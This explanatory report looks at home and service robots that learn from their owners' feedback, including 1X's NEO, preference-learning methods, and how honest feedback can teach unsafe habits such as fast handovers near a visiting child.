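# Home and service robots that learn from their owners: safety, bystanders and liability

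## Which robots learn from their owners, and what they can learn

Home and service robots are machines that sense their surroundings and do physical work for people outside industrial production. The familiar ones are vacuums, lawnmowers, and companions such as Sony's robot dog Aibo. Since late 2025, companies have also taken deposits for home humanoids, robots with two arms and hands that their makers market for laundry, tidying and fetching.

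Businesses buy professional service robots to carry trays in restaurants, scrub supermarket floors, deliver parcels along pavements or bring things to residents in care homes. Most of the people around these robots had no say in the purchase.

An industrial arm works under different conditions from a home robot. It repeats a programmed motion in a factory, often behind a fence. Even in a collaborative application, where a person shares the workspace with the moving arm, an employer decides who may enter and trains them first, which nobody does in a home kitchen.

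A robot's shape does not determine which group it belongs to, and product law uses yet another classification. AGCO, a maker of farm equipment, plans to put humanoids on a factory floor in Kansas in 2027, while the property company Mitsubishi Estate already has humanoids at work in its Tokyo headquarters, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The same trade site cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, which brought the year's total above 38,000. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, not homes.

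Some home and service robots behave differently a month after delivery because of their owner's feedback. The owner is the person or business that keeps the robot and whose feedback it follows. Owner feedback is any signal from the owner that changes what the robot does later, such as an instruction, a rating, a choice, a demonstration, a push on the arm or a shouted "stop". A bystander is anyone the robot can affect or record who did not give the feedback in question, such as a spouse who never set up the robot, a guest, a carer or a passer-by.

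### Four things that go by the name of learning

Makers use the word "learn" loosely, and it covers at least four different changes:

- Changing a setting. The owner picks a value that the maker has offered, such as a cleaning time. The program stays as it was, apart from that value.
- Remembering a fact about the household. The robot stores a floor plan, a face or a shopping list and looks it up later.
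- Adapting a model for one user. The numbers inside the robot's control program that came out of training, its weights, shift to fit one household's feedback. The robot then moves differently even when nobody has asked it to.
- Retraining the fleet. The maker collects data from many homes, trains a new version of the model and sends it to every robot as a software update.

An ordinary command belongs to none of these. In its privacy FAQ for Astro, a home robot that moves around by itself, Amazon gives the example of an owner who says "Astro, follow me". Astro follows, and its later behavior doesn't have to change.

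Memory is the most common kind of real learning in home robots, and it is often quite narrow. Aibo uses face recognition to remember family members. Voxel, a two-legged home robot from the New York startup Tuesday Labs, is supposed to tell owners where it last saw their keys. However, *Media Monitor* (2026), citing the newsletter The Rundown Robotics, reports that Voxel needs a major hardware redesign and that the company is aiming for deliveries in 2028 or later.

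The four changes differ considerably in how easy they are to see or reverse. An owner can read a setting on a screen and change it back. A stored fact is nearly as easy to handle if the maker shows the owner what the robot has stored. Adapted weights are harder to check and undo because they contain no readable description of a change, such as the robot moving faster than it used to. Once data from a home has gone into a shared model, removing its influence is harder still. The technology lawyer Kathleen McGee, interviewed for TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), called a model trained on such data "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

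Personalization is a lasting change to a robot to suit a particular user or household, made through settings, memory or adapted weights. Fleet retraining, by contrast, applies what the maker gathered in some homes to the robots in all the others.

### What 1X NEO does

The home robot with the most ambitious claims about learning is NEO, a humanoid from the California company 1X. It stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), which launched the robot on October 28, 2025, lists many abilities, and these fall into different categories among the four kinds of learning.

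NEO has settings. Owners give it a list of chores and a time to do them, and can manage the schedule from a phone.

1X's NEO robot also has memory. Jang and colleagues say it recalls earlier conversations, keeps grocery lists, tracks progress in language lessons and adapts its responses over time. 1X's specification page, *NEO*, lists memory as a way to "personalize your experience". All the examples concern conversation and household information, not how the robot moves.

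Fleet retraining is the best documented of the four. According to 1X's FAQ, which TechRadar quotes, the company uses data from real tasks in homes to build NEO's "base intelligence" and improve its abilities and safety. Owners can opt out, and 1X says it does not build profiles of them from this data.

It is much less clear whether NEO adapts its movements to a single owner. Jang and colleagues write that the robot will "learn and develop new skills" with continued use, but also that it gains abilities with every software update, which sounds like learning shared across the fleet. The specification page lists continuous AI-based adaptation only under calibration of the robot's drive, so it probably refers to keeping the motors accurate.

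When NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a remote expert, a 1X employee who guides the robot through it from a distance. The company says this also helps NEO learn. Here too, it does not say whether the lesson stays with that one robot or goes into the next model for everyone. The difference may hardly matter to the owner, but it could matter a lot to a guest in another house, where the robot might act on a lesson its owner never taught it.

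### Whether NEO has reached customers

As of early November 2026, public evidence suggests that 1X's robots are in its own buildings and employees' homes but have not yet been delivered to customers. The company sold its first year's production within five days of the launch. But in the spring of 2026 Oitzman, an editor at the trade publication The Robot Report, wrote that the factory in Hayward, California was supplying robots for research and internal home testing, and that public shipments would follow later in the year. Chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote in 1X's *NEO Factory* that the company would expand those tests among employees and keep working on the product "until it's ready for the general audience". By May the target for the first private customers in the United States was the end of the year, according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*.

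Headlines have sometimes overstated the arrival of humanoids in homes. The title of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an October article in a Russian technology magazine, announces that humanoids have finally arrived in apartments, but the summary says only that NEO is on sale and works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. On November 3, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming". By then, some 1X employees had taken home defective NEO heads, without bodies, and were using them to run their televisions and other devices. 1X may have delivered its first robots in the weeks since, but this is unconfirmed.

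Nobody outside 1X has yet been able to observe one of its NEO robots in one family's home for a year and see what it learns. Statements about how NEO learns from its owners come from 1X and rest on the company's own tests.

### From a spoken request to a movement

In robotics, a policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions. It repeatedly takes in camera images and joint positions and sends commands to the motors.

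1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes how a robot turns its owner's spoken request into movement. When the owner says "bring me that bottle", a language model running on a computer outside the robot infers from the conversation what the owner wants. A second program converts that goal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Redwood, the policy that controls the robot's movements, receives the vector along with the camera images, the joint positions and the forces on the joints. About five times a second, it produces commands for the arms, hands, pelvis and legs together. Redwood has 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and runs on the robot.

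An owner's request selects a goal for Redwood but does not change the model's weights. Redwood's existing training determines how the robot carries out that goal. The training happens elsewhere, on recordings of robots in 1X's offices and employees' homes, some remotely controlled and some acting autonomously.

1X says on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that training on both successes and failures lets NEO "learn from every interaction". But in the technical description, only successful attempts train the robot's movements, while failed ones train just side predictions, such as where the robot's hands and the relevant objects are in the image. Training on an attempt in which NEO dropped a mug would therefore help the model locate mugs, but would not directly teach it a better grip.

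In January 2026, 1X introduced another policy for NEO, the 1X World Model. It takes one camera image and a written request, and generates a short video of the robot carrying out the request. A separate program then computes the movements that would produce that video, and the robot performs them. In its press release, 1X (2026) called this "the starting point of NEO's ability to teach itself" nearly anything an owner could ask for.

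The test results are more modest. In a technical post published the same day, 1X (2026) reported that the robot could do several tasks absent from its robot training data, including some that required two hands and some that involved a person, and that success rates were stable across a range of actions. Pouring and drawing remained difficult. The robot succeeded in pulling a tissue from a box 30% of the time, and 45% when the system generated eight videos and the robot acted on the best. 1X wrote that a nonzero success rate on many tasks could make self-teaching possible, and looked forward to a future in which NEO teaches itself.

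The system was also slow. It needed 11 seconds to generate five seconds of motion and one more second to extract the movements. A robot working this way would start to move based on an image about 12 seconds old, and a small child can cross a room in that time. 1X lists faster generation and replanning during the task as future work, and the figures will have improved since January. Still, in July Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control their force, were impressive but that the robot needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

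### The tea example

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A person who lives alone has a home robot that hands over a mug of tea each morning. At first the hand carrying the mug moves at 0.5 metres per second. The owner says this is slow. The robot speeds up a little, the owner is pleased, and some days later the owner asks it to speed up again. Eventually the hand moves at 1.0 metre per second. Ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down, the hand now covers the last half metre in half a second instead of one second.

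The robot in the example is not NEO, and 1X's descriptions of NEO do not mention owners being able to make a lasting change to its handover speed. But 1X lists a hand speed of 8.0 metres per second for NEO, eight times the speed of the faster handover in the example, so a robot with similar hardware would be fast enough for either handover.

Any of the four kinds of learning could raise the robot's handover speed to 1.0 metre per second. The owner might have moved a slider. The robot might have stored a note that this person likes to be handed tea quickly, which its language model reads before every handover. Feedback might have changed the policy's weights, in which case the robot may also use the new speed in other tasks, such as passing scissors. Or the maker might have found that owners generally prefer quick handovers and trained the next update to make them faster.

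Many learning methods rely on a reward function, a numerical score of the robot's behavior that the robot learns to maximize. A simple one for serving tea could give 10 points for a delivered mug and subtract 2 for each second the handover lasts. A one-second handover then scores 8 and a half-second handover scores 9, so training favors the faster one. Unless somebody adds a term for bystanders, a half-second handover past a child's face earns the same 9 points as one in an empty kitchen.

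Then a relative visits with a toddler. The toddler's head is at about the height of the moving mug, and the toddler does not know that the robot moves quickly or that tea is hot. The faster handover had suited everyone it affected until then, but it is now unsafe personalization, meaning personalization that unintentionally raises the risk of harm.

A safety function, meaning a part of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, might still protect the child. A speed limit is a safety function if the robot enforces it whatever the policy commands. So is a protective stop, which halts the arm when a sensor detects somebody too close. A policy that has learned to slow down near people most of the time offers weaker protection, because further training can change it. Padding softens a blow that the controls failed to prevent. Under "safety", NEO's specification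 page lists a soft body, covered joints, a figure for head impact, light tendon drives and water resistance. The page lists no speed limit or protective stop. NEO may well have both, but a buyer could not learn from that page how fast the hand may move when a child is near, or whether an owner's requests could raise that limit.

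## How owner feedback is turned into robot behavior

An owner who wants tea sooner can pick the faster of two handovers, pull the robot's hand along, stop the robot or complain aloud. The robot may also observe the owner's habits without receiving any deliberate feedback. In each case, software has to convert the signal into something the robot can store, such as a score, a rule or a recorded example, and then use it to change how the robot moves. Most of these conversions involve guessing what the owner meant.

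### Choices between two behaviors

In the simplest arrangement, the robot hands the owner a mug twice, once quickly and once slowly, and asks which handover the owner liked better. The robot uses the answer to update its estimate of the owner's reward function, then picks movements that score well under the new estimate.

To learn from such answers, the software needs a model of how people choose. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

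P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the reward scores of the two behaviors, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As R(A) rises further above R(B), the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for an owner who sometimes picks the behavior they like less.

Suppose the owner either likes speed (w = +1) or dislikes it (w = -1), and the robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. The fast handover scores w and the slow one scores 0. An owner who likes speed picks the fast handover with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. An owner who dislikes speed picks it with probability 0.37 / (0.37 + 1) = 0.27.

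Now the owner picks the fast handover. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this owner likes speed is (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73. Each further fast choice multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the probability rises to 0.88 after two choices and 0.95 after three. If the owner then picks the slow handover once, the probability drops back to 0.88.

The robot may change its behavior long before it is confident. After one answer, the expected value of w is 0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46, so the fast handover has a higher expected score than the slow one. A robot that maximizes expected reward would then switch to fast handovers, unless its maker programmed it to wait for more evidence.

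A realistic reward function has more than one feature. It might add up weighted scores for speed, the distance between the robot's hand and the owner's body, and how far the mug tilts. The robot would learn the weight for each feature, but it cannot learn anything about a feature the designers left out.

Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes alternatives to simple either-or choices. People can answer "about the same", say how strongly they prefer one option, or say whether they want more or less of something, such as speed. Each gives the robot more information per question.

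An owner can also label a single behavior good or bad. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns such labels into a reward function using nearly the same formula, in which the probability of the label "good" is exp R / (exp R + 1). This amounts to a Bradley-Terry choice between the behavior, with a score of R, and an imaginary alternative with a score of 0.

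### Choosing the most informative question

Owners will not answer hundreds of questions, so the software can use active querying to learn from fewer. Before asking, it calculates how much each possible question is expected to reduce its uncertainty, then asks the one with the largest expected reduction. Formally, it picks the pair of behaviors S to ask about that maximizes I(q; w | D, S), the mutual information between the owner's answer q and the unknown weights w, given the answers D collected so far.

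Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. In the tea example, the robot starts with two equally likely possibilities, which is one bit of uncertainty. Whichever handover the owner picks, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, which leaves 0.84 bits. The question therefore yields 0.16 bits of information.

If the two handovers differed a tenth as much in score, the question would yield only 0.002 bits of information, because the owner's answer would be nearly random whatever their taste. If the scores differed twice as much, it would yield 0.47 bits. Once the owner has picked the fast handover three times, asking the original question again yields only 0.03 bits, so the robot would do better to ask about something else, such as how close to the owner its hand should stop.

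Bıyık reports that choosing questions by mutual information made learning about ten times as data-efficient as the best earlier methods. The approach also gives a rule for when to stop asking. But the formula measures only information, not risk. In the example, the most informative comparison includes the fastest handover, which is risky to demonstrate with hot tea. The designers therefore have to exclude dangerous options before the robot chooses what to ask.

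### Physical corrections

Instead of answering a question, the owner might take hold of the robot's hand and pull the mug closer. A compliant arm yields immediately, but whether the robot moves differently the next day depends on how its software uses the pull.

Older robots treated a push as a disturbance and returned to the planned path as soon as the person let go. *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction*, a 2017 paper, helped establish a different reading, in which the push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. The software compares the path the robot had planned with the path the person's push implies, and shifts the weights toward the second:

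new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path - features of planned path)

The number α sets how far one correction moves the weights. Suppose the robot planned to move at 0.5 metres per second and stop 0.3 metres from the owner's chest, but the owner pulls the robot's hand so that it moves at 0.7 metres per second and stops at 0.2 metres. The weight on speed then rises by 0.2α and the weight on distance falls by 0.1α. A robot that plans its movements from the reward function can apply the new weights to the rest of the same handover. It will also stop closer to the owner next time, even if the owner only wanted it to move faster.

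Corrections carry a lot of information, but *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that they demand effort and some skill from the user. Full demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot the whole movement, have the same drawback and possibly a more basic one. ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* summarizes a University of Massachusetts Lowell study in which people taught a robot arm short household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. They wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had, so a robot that copied them faithfully would have learned something they did not want.

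In the same experiments, preferences differed between users and between tasks, especially in how smooth a movement should be. That is a reason to be careful about applying what a robot learned from handing over tea to handing over other objects.

### Stops and interventions

A stop is both a safety function and a form of feedback. As a safety function, it halts the arm, and it should do so whether or not the robot learns anything from it. As feedback, it shows that the owner objected to something, but usually not what the objection was.

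Bıyık describes several simple ways of learning from interventions. The software can subtract reward whenever a person steps in, mark the movement just before the intervention as forbidden, or treat whatever the person did next as a demonstration. All of these methods discard some of the information in the timing of the intervention, because people often stop a robot when they expect something to go wrong, before it has.

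MILE, a method from Bıyık's research group, models that decision. A person who is watching the robot compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if the improvement seems worth the trouble. Leaving out the averaging over possible actions, the formula is:

P(intervention) = Φ(gain from taking over - cost of intervening)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and rises toward 1. Suppose intervening takes the owner 1 point of effort. If a fast handover bothers the owner enough that intervening would gain 2 points, the probability of an intervention is Φ(2 − 1) = 0.84. If the handover is fine and intervening would gain nothing, the probability is Φ(0 − 1) = 0.16.

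Under this model, an owner who does nothing is also giving feedback. If the robot makes a fast handover and the owner lets it happen, the probability that the owner was content rises from 0.5 to 0.84. With these invented numbers, one silent acceptance is stronger evidence than one explicit choice in the Bradley-Terry example.

How much the robot can infer from silence depends heavily on how much effort it takes to intervene. If the owner's hands are full and the effort is 3 points instead of 1, an unhappy owner would intervene only 16% of the time, and silence raises the probability that the owner is happy only to 0.54. Software that assumed the lower effort would badly overestimate the owner's approval. Bıyık limits the inference to people who are present and able to intervene.

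### Improving from corrections on the job

The methods described so far adjust a few weights on named features. Many current robots instead run a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It has no separate weight for speed that a correction could raise. The usual solution is to record the correction as an example and retrain the network later.

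This idea has a history of several years. Sirius, as *ESI* (2026) summarizes it, trained a policy on both the robot's own work and human interventions and gave some examples more weight than others. The best-documented recent system is RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how it works:

1. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
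2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Its reward function subtracts one point for every step and a large penalty for failure.
3. The software uses these predictions to judge each stretch of movement. If 100 steps remained and 10 steps later only 80 remain, the robot did 10 steps better than expected, and this surplus is called the advantage.
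4. Movements with a high enough advantage get a tag marking them as good, and the others get a tag marking them as bad. Expert corrections always get the good tag, whatever the value function predicts.
5. The policy trains on all the examples together with their tags. At work, it always receives the good tag as an input, which steers it toward the better movements.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On espresso and on varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after training on its own experience, and about half as many attempts failed. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

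Corrections account for only part of the robot's improvement. For boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with expert interventions, and output dropped after the first round before doubling. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot improved its output by 50% without corrections. In a stricter test, also without corrections, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes, and write that even experts cannot use them to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. The robot got faster because its reward function penalized every step.

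The people correcting these robots were trained operators, not owners at home, and the rule that a correction is always good relies on their skill. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a 2026 paper on humanoids for shops, keeps this rule by giving human interventions a positive signal regardless of their estimated advantage. If a manufacturer applied the same rule to owner feedback, an impatient tug on the robot's arm would enter the training data as an example of good work.

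### Spoken comments

Talking takes less effort than pushing a robot's arm or comparing two movements. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken comments was almost twice as fast as learning from pairwise choices, since people needed to watch only one movement before commenting. Their choice of which aspect to comment on also gave the robot information about what mattered to them.

The easiest way to store a comment is as text. TidyBot, a tidying robot from 2023, used a language model to derive general sorting rules from a few examples of where a person puts things. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) extended this to feedback during daily life. The system stores direct instructions and infers preferences when a person rearranges what the robot has put down. The language model reads the stored preferences whenever it plans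 a new task. When they no longer fit into its input, the model condenses them into broader statements about the person. This could turn "wants morning tea quickly" into "likes quick service", which would also apply to many other tasks.

A comment can also change a policy directly. In Yell At Your Robot, a 2024 system that *ESI* describes, spoken corrections improve the high-level policy, which decides what the robot does next. ReWiND, a method in Bıyık's overview, instead uses a language description of a task to score the robot's progress as it practices. An hour of practice on a real two-armed robot improved the starting policies by a factor of five.

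Turning a remark into an explicit rule takes more interpretation. "Too fast" might mean that the owner cannot grasp the mug in time, so only handovers need to slow down. It might also mean that the approaching robot is frightening, so it should slow down whenever it comes near. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) presents a system for people with paralysis that tries to work out which meaning is intended before writing a rule.

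The system receives a description of the user's abilities and equipment, a list of the phases of the task, the settings it may change and a transcript of what the user said. A language model first sorts the user's remarks into categories that occupational therapists use, such as physical abilities, surroundings and habits. It then writes a default for each setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. If the user said that the robot frightened them as it approached, the model might write "default speed medium; if approaching the user, speed low, because the user felt unsafe".

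Next, the model converts these statements into a decision tree for each setting, a chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to a value. For example, the tree for speed could return "low" if the robot is approaching the user and "medium" if it is not. The robot's ordinary control software then carries out the movement using these values.

Language models do not give the same output every time, so the system produces ten sets of trees and a different language model grades them. The grader checks that each question tests one observable condition, that the branches are distinct and that every path ends in a permitted setting. If no set gets full marks, the system asks a person to review the result. The grader checks only the form of a rule, so a tree that always returned "high" for the speed of tea handovers could pass.

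### The study with users with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues tested this approach with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis, seven women and three men, with an average age of 45. Each watched videos of a wheeled robot with one arm fetching objects in a kitchen for a user. The researchers steered the arm remotely so that every participant saw the same performance. Participants then gave their preferences on speed, distance and how often the robot should announce what it was doing, using three methods in varying order.

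The questionnaire was quickest, at 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words. Covering every combination in the pairwise method would have taken 153 comparisons, and participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. This test of exhaustive comparison does not show how participants would have coped with active querying, though Shankar and colleagues argue that active querying also requires more interaction than these users can manage.

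Participants rated free comments as less demanding than pairwise comparison on every scale. Compared with the questionnaire, comments required less mental and physical effort, but average scores for overall effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher scores to one participant who had just finished the exhausting pairwise task. With only ten participants, one outlier can have that effect.

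Two experts checked the translation into rules and found all 42 preference statements in the decision trees. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the participants had asked for, and the participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them.

However, the participants only reacted to videos and then reviewed a description of the planned behavior, and the learned trees have not yet controlled a real robot. The task also excluded direct handovers. The system learns once, before use, and does not adjust as the user becomes accustomed to the robot, which the therapists noted as a shortcoming. The study therefore supports the claim that speech is an easy way to set a robot's initial rules, but it does not show how well those rules would work after a month of daily use.

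### Passive observation of habits

A robot can also learn from what people do when they are not trying to teach it. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses observation to work out which tasks a person wants help with. Every 2.5 seconds, a vision-language model uses a camera image to describe where the user is and what they are doing. A larger model rates each task on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory.

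The software labels each task 0 if the person does it alone and 1 if they hand it to the robot. Before each new request, it fits a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to the past seven days of labeled tasks. The model estimates the probability that this user would want help with a task, based on the task's demands. If the user lifts light things but always asks the robot to lift heavy ones, the model learns to associate heavy lifting with requests for help.

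The system uses this preference model when a request is vague. In one test, it received videos of a user at a washing machine and the request "help me with the laundry". It generated candidate tasks and ranked each by multiplying a relevance score by a score for how likely this user was to want help with it. In three scenarios with ten trials each, at least one of the top two suggestions suited both the user and the task in 9, 10 and 10 trials. Without the preference score, both top suggestions missed the user's particular need in 7 of 10 trials in one scenario and 6 of 10 in another.

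The system took about a minute on average to produce its suggestions, or about 20 seconds with less computation and somewhat worse results. In the test on a physical robot, members of the research team played the receptionist, students and instructor, so nobody has yet shown that the system correctly infers the habits of ordinary users. It also learns only what to help with. For example, it might learn that the owner always asks for help with hot drinks, but not how fast to carry them.

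Other systems combine observation with explicit feedback. Aliasghari and Nejat describe one that watched people do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and adjusted its estimates further when they pressed buttons to approve or disapprove. An earlier system they cite asked users about delegating a few household tasks and represented those tasks through abstract concepts such as "fragile", so it could predict how users would want it to handle other tasks.

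### Policies that take the preference as an input

Retraining a network for each owner is slow. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the owner's preference as an input, along with the camera images and joint positions. The maker trains one policy on many ways of doing a task. The weights then stay fixed, and the robot does the task differently when the preference changes.

Robledo and colleagues built such a policy for tasks in which the right amount of pressure or tension is a matter of taste. During training, one network compresses each demonstration into a single number, z, that represents the demonstration's style. The policy learns to reproduce the movement from z and the sensor readings. An extra term in the training objective keeps differences in z proportional to differences between movements, so equal steps in z produce roughly equal changes in behavior.

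During use, a language model reads the owner's remark and picks a new value of z. Its input also includes the current value and descriptions of the two ends of the scale, such as "wipe softly" and "wipe firmly". Its instructions set the change at 10 to 20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30 to 40% for "much more".

In the tea example, suppose the scale runs from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second. Each "a bit faster" then adds 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, so a handover that started at 0.5 reaches 1.0 after three to five such remarks. The owner cannot make the robot move faster than the top of the scale by asking, but that limit is only the fastest movement the maker included in the training data.

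Robledo and colleagues tried the method on simulated wiping and on a real arm that folded a T-shirt with a person. The method came closer to the requested style than policies that received the words directly, unless those policies had labels for every style in the training data. The tests used only 30 demonstrations for wiping and 15 for folding, and a language model wrote the requests. The scale covers only one quality at a time, so it cannot handle a request such as "firmly but slowly".

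Another option is to write the preference into the policy's text input, next to the task. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested current vision-language-action models this way on 312 simulated tasks, with preferences such as speeding up, avoiding an object and picking up a mug by its handle. The models struggled to follow preferences they had not been trained on. They could learn single preferences from demonstrations, but still had difficulty transferring them to new situations, combining them and resolving conflicts between them. Adding "the owner likes quick handovers" to a robot's prompt may therefore accomplish little if the policy never learned what a quick handover is.

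### Where the learned preference is stored

An owner's wish for faster tea can be stored in several places inside the robot, and the place determines how soon the robot's behavior changes.

| Place | What the robot stores | When behavior changes | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory | A sentence, such as "likes tea quickly" | At the next request | Delete the sentence |
| Policy input | A number on a scale | At the next movement | Restore the old number |
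| Decision tree | A rule with conditions | After the software rebuilds the tree | Edit the rule |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | After minutes of training | Remove the adapter |
| Reward function | Scores for behavior | At once if the robot plans from it, otherwise after retraining | Restore the old scores and retrain if necessary |
| Policy weights | Numbers with no readable meaning | After a round of retraining | Reload an earlier version |

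An adapter is a middle option between changing a network's input and retraining the whole network. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them. In LoRA, a popular type of adapter, the addition to a grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which holds a million weights, the thin grids could be 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so only 16,000 numbers need training.

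HAND, a method in Bıyık's overview, teaches a robot a task from one video of a person's hand. The software searches the robot's past recordings for movements that resemble the hand's path, then trains a LoRA adapter on the best matches. The robot learned complex tasks in under four minutes, which is fast enough for an owner to change a robot's weights in everyday use. The owner could also remove the whole adapter if the maker provided a way.

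A robot can also store the preference in a reward function, but Kim and colleagues argue that one owner's labels are too few and too noisy to support a reliable one, and that a maker cannot validate a separate policy for every customer. Their method sorts users with similar tastes into a few groups and trains one reward function and one policy for each group. An owner's robot therefore partly reflects the labels of strangers in the same group. In simulated walking and running tasks, this method worked better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user.

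Changing the main weights can fit a policy closely to one person, but the new weights then contain information about that person. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) notes that a developer with access to a user's personal policy can infer that user's preferences from it. Another problem is gradual drift. To guard against it, Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original pretrained model and used all the data collected for the task so far, instead of continuing from the previous round's weights.

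*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) separates two loops in a robot that keeps learning. A fast loop controls movement over milliseconds to seconds without changing the learned parts, and a slow loop updates those parts over hours to months. The survey finds that researchers increasingly put changes made after deployment into small, reversible modules. It favors keeping preferences as inputs or explicit limits, because people can then inspect and undo them without retraining.

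Even an easily reversible preference applies until something prompts the robot or its owner to change it. Nguyen and colleagues note that robots can detect a worn joint or an unfamiliar room with their sensors, but get no clear signal when the person they serve wants something different. In the tea example, the preference for speed would still apply when the toddler arrived, wherever the robot had stored it.

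## How ordinary feedback can teach an unsafe habit

In the tea example, the owner truthfully told the robot that faster tea was better, and it was until the toddler visited. Honest feedback like this can teach an unsafe habit in several ways. In most of them, the software records something slightly different from what the owner meant, or something that was true only for the rooms and people involved at the time.

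### A situation that never arose during teaching

Here are two descriptions of the owner that both fit everything the robot has observed:

- Always fast: the owner likes quick handovers whoever is in the room.
- Fast when alone: the owner likes quick handovers only when no child is near.

For months, no child visits. Each morning the owner compares a fast handover with a slow one and, under either description, picks the fast one with the Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73. Bayes' rule weighs the descriptions by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the owner's choice under one description divided by its probability under the other:

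odds after the choice = odds before × (0.73 / 0.73) = odds before × 1

Three hundred such choices leave the odds unchanged, because each one multiplies them by 1. An occasional slow choice also leaves them unchanged, because its ratio is 0.27 / 0.27. A few mornings were enough for the robot to work out whether the owner liked speed at all, because each fast choice multiplied those odds by 2.72. But the robot gets no evidence from those mornings about what the owner would want with a child in the kitchen.

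The robot's behavior on the day of the visit therefore depends on its prior, the odds it started with.

Suppose that a fast handover near a child scores +1 if the owner always likes speed and -1 if the owner likes it only when alone, while a slow handover scores 0. If the software starts with a probability of 0.9 for "always likes speed", the fast handover has an expected score of 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, and the robot moves fast. If it starts with 0.3, the expected score is 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4, and the robot slows down. Two robots with these different starting probabilities could receive identical feedback for a year, and one could still move fast near a toddler while the other slows down.

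The robot's choice also depends on the assumed penalty for a mistake. If a fast handover near a child scores -10 for the owner who likes speed only when alone, even the robot that starts at 0.9 gets an expected score of 0.9 - 1.0 = -0.1 and slows down.

The robot's maker may never have written this prior down. If the reward function has a weight for speed but no term for children, "fast when alone" has a prior probability of zero, and no amount of feedback can raise it, because updating only multiplies that zero. In a large neural network, the prior comes from the earlier training data and from whichever patterns the network learns most easily.

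Feedback with a child present would quickly distinguish between the two descriptions. If the owner picks the slow handover once while the toddler is in the room, the probability of "always fast" drops from 0.9 to 0.77, and after three such choices it is 0.31. But to get this feedback, the robot has to demonstrate a fast handover near a toddler.

### Rewards that fit the choices and still fail

Researchers use the term causal confusion for a related problem, in which the software learns to reward something that merely accompanied the behavior people liked. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from preferences.

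The study used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which a program used to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of movements. A network learned a reward from these preferences. One policy then trained on the learned reward and, for comparison, another trained on the true reward.

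| Simulated task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Task success with the learned reward | Task success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

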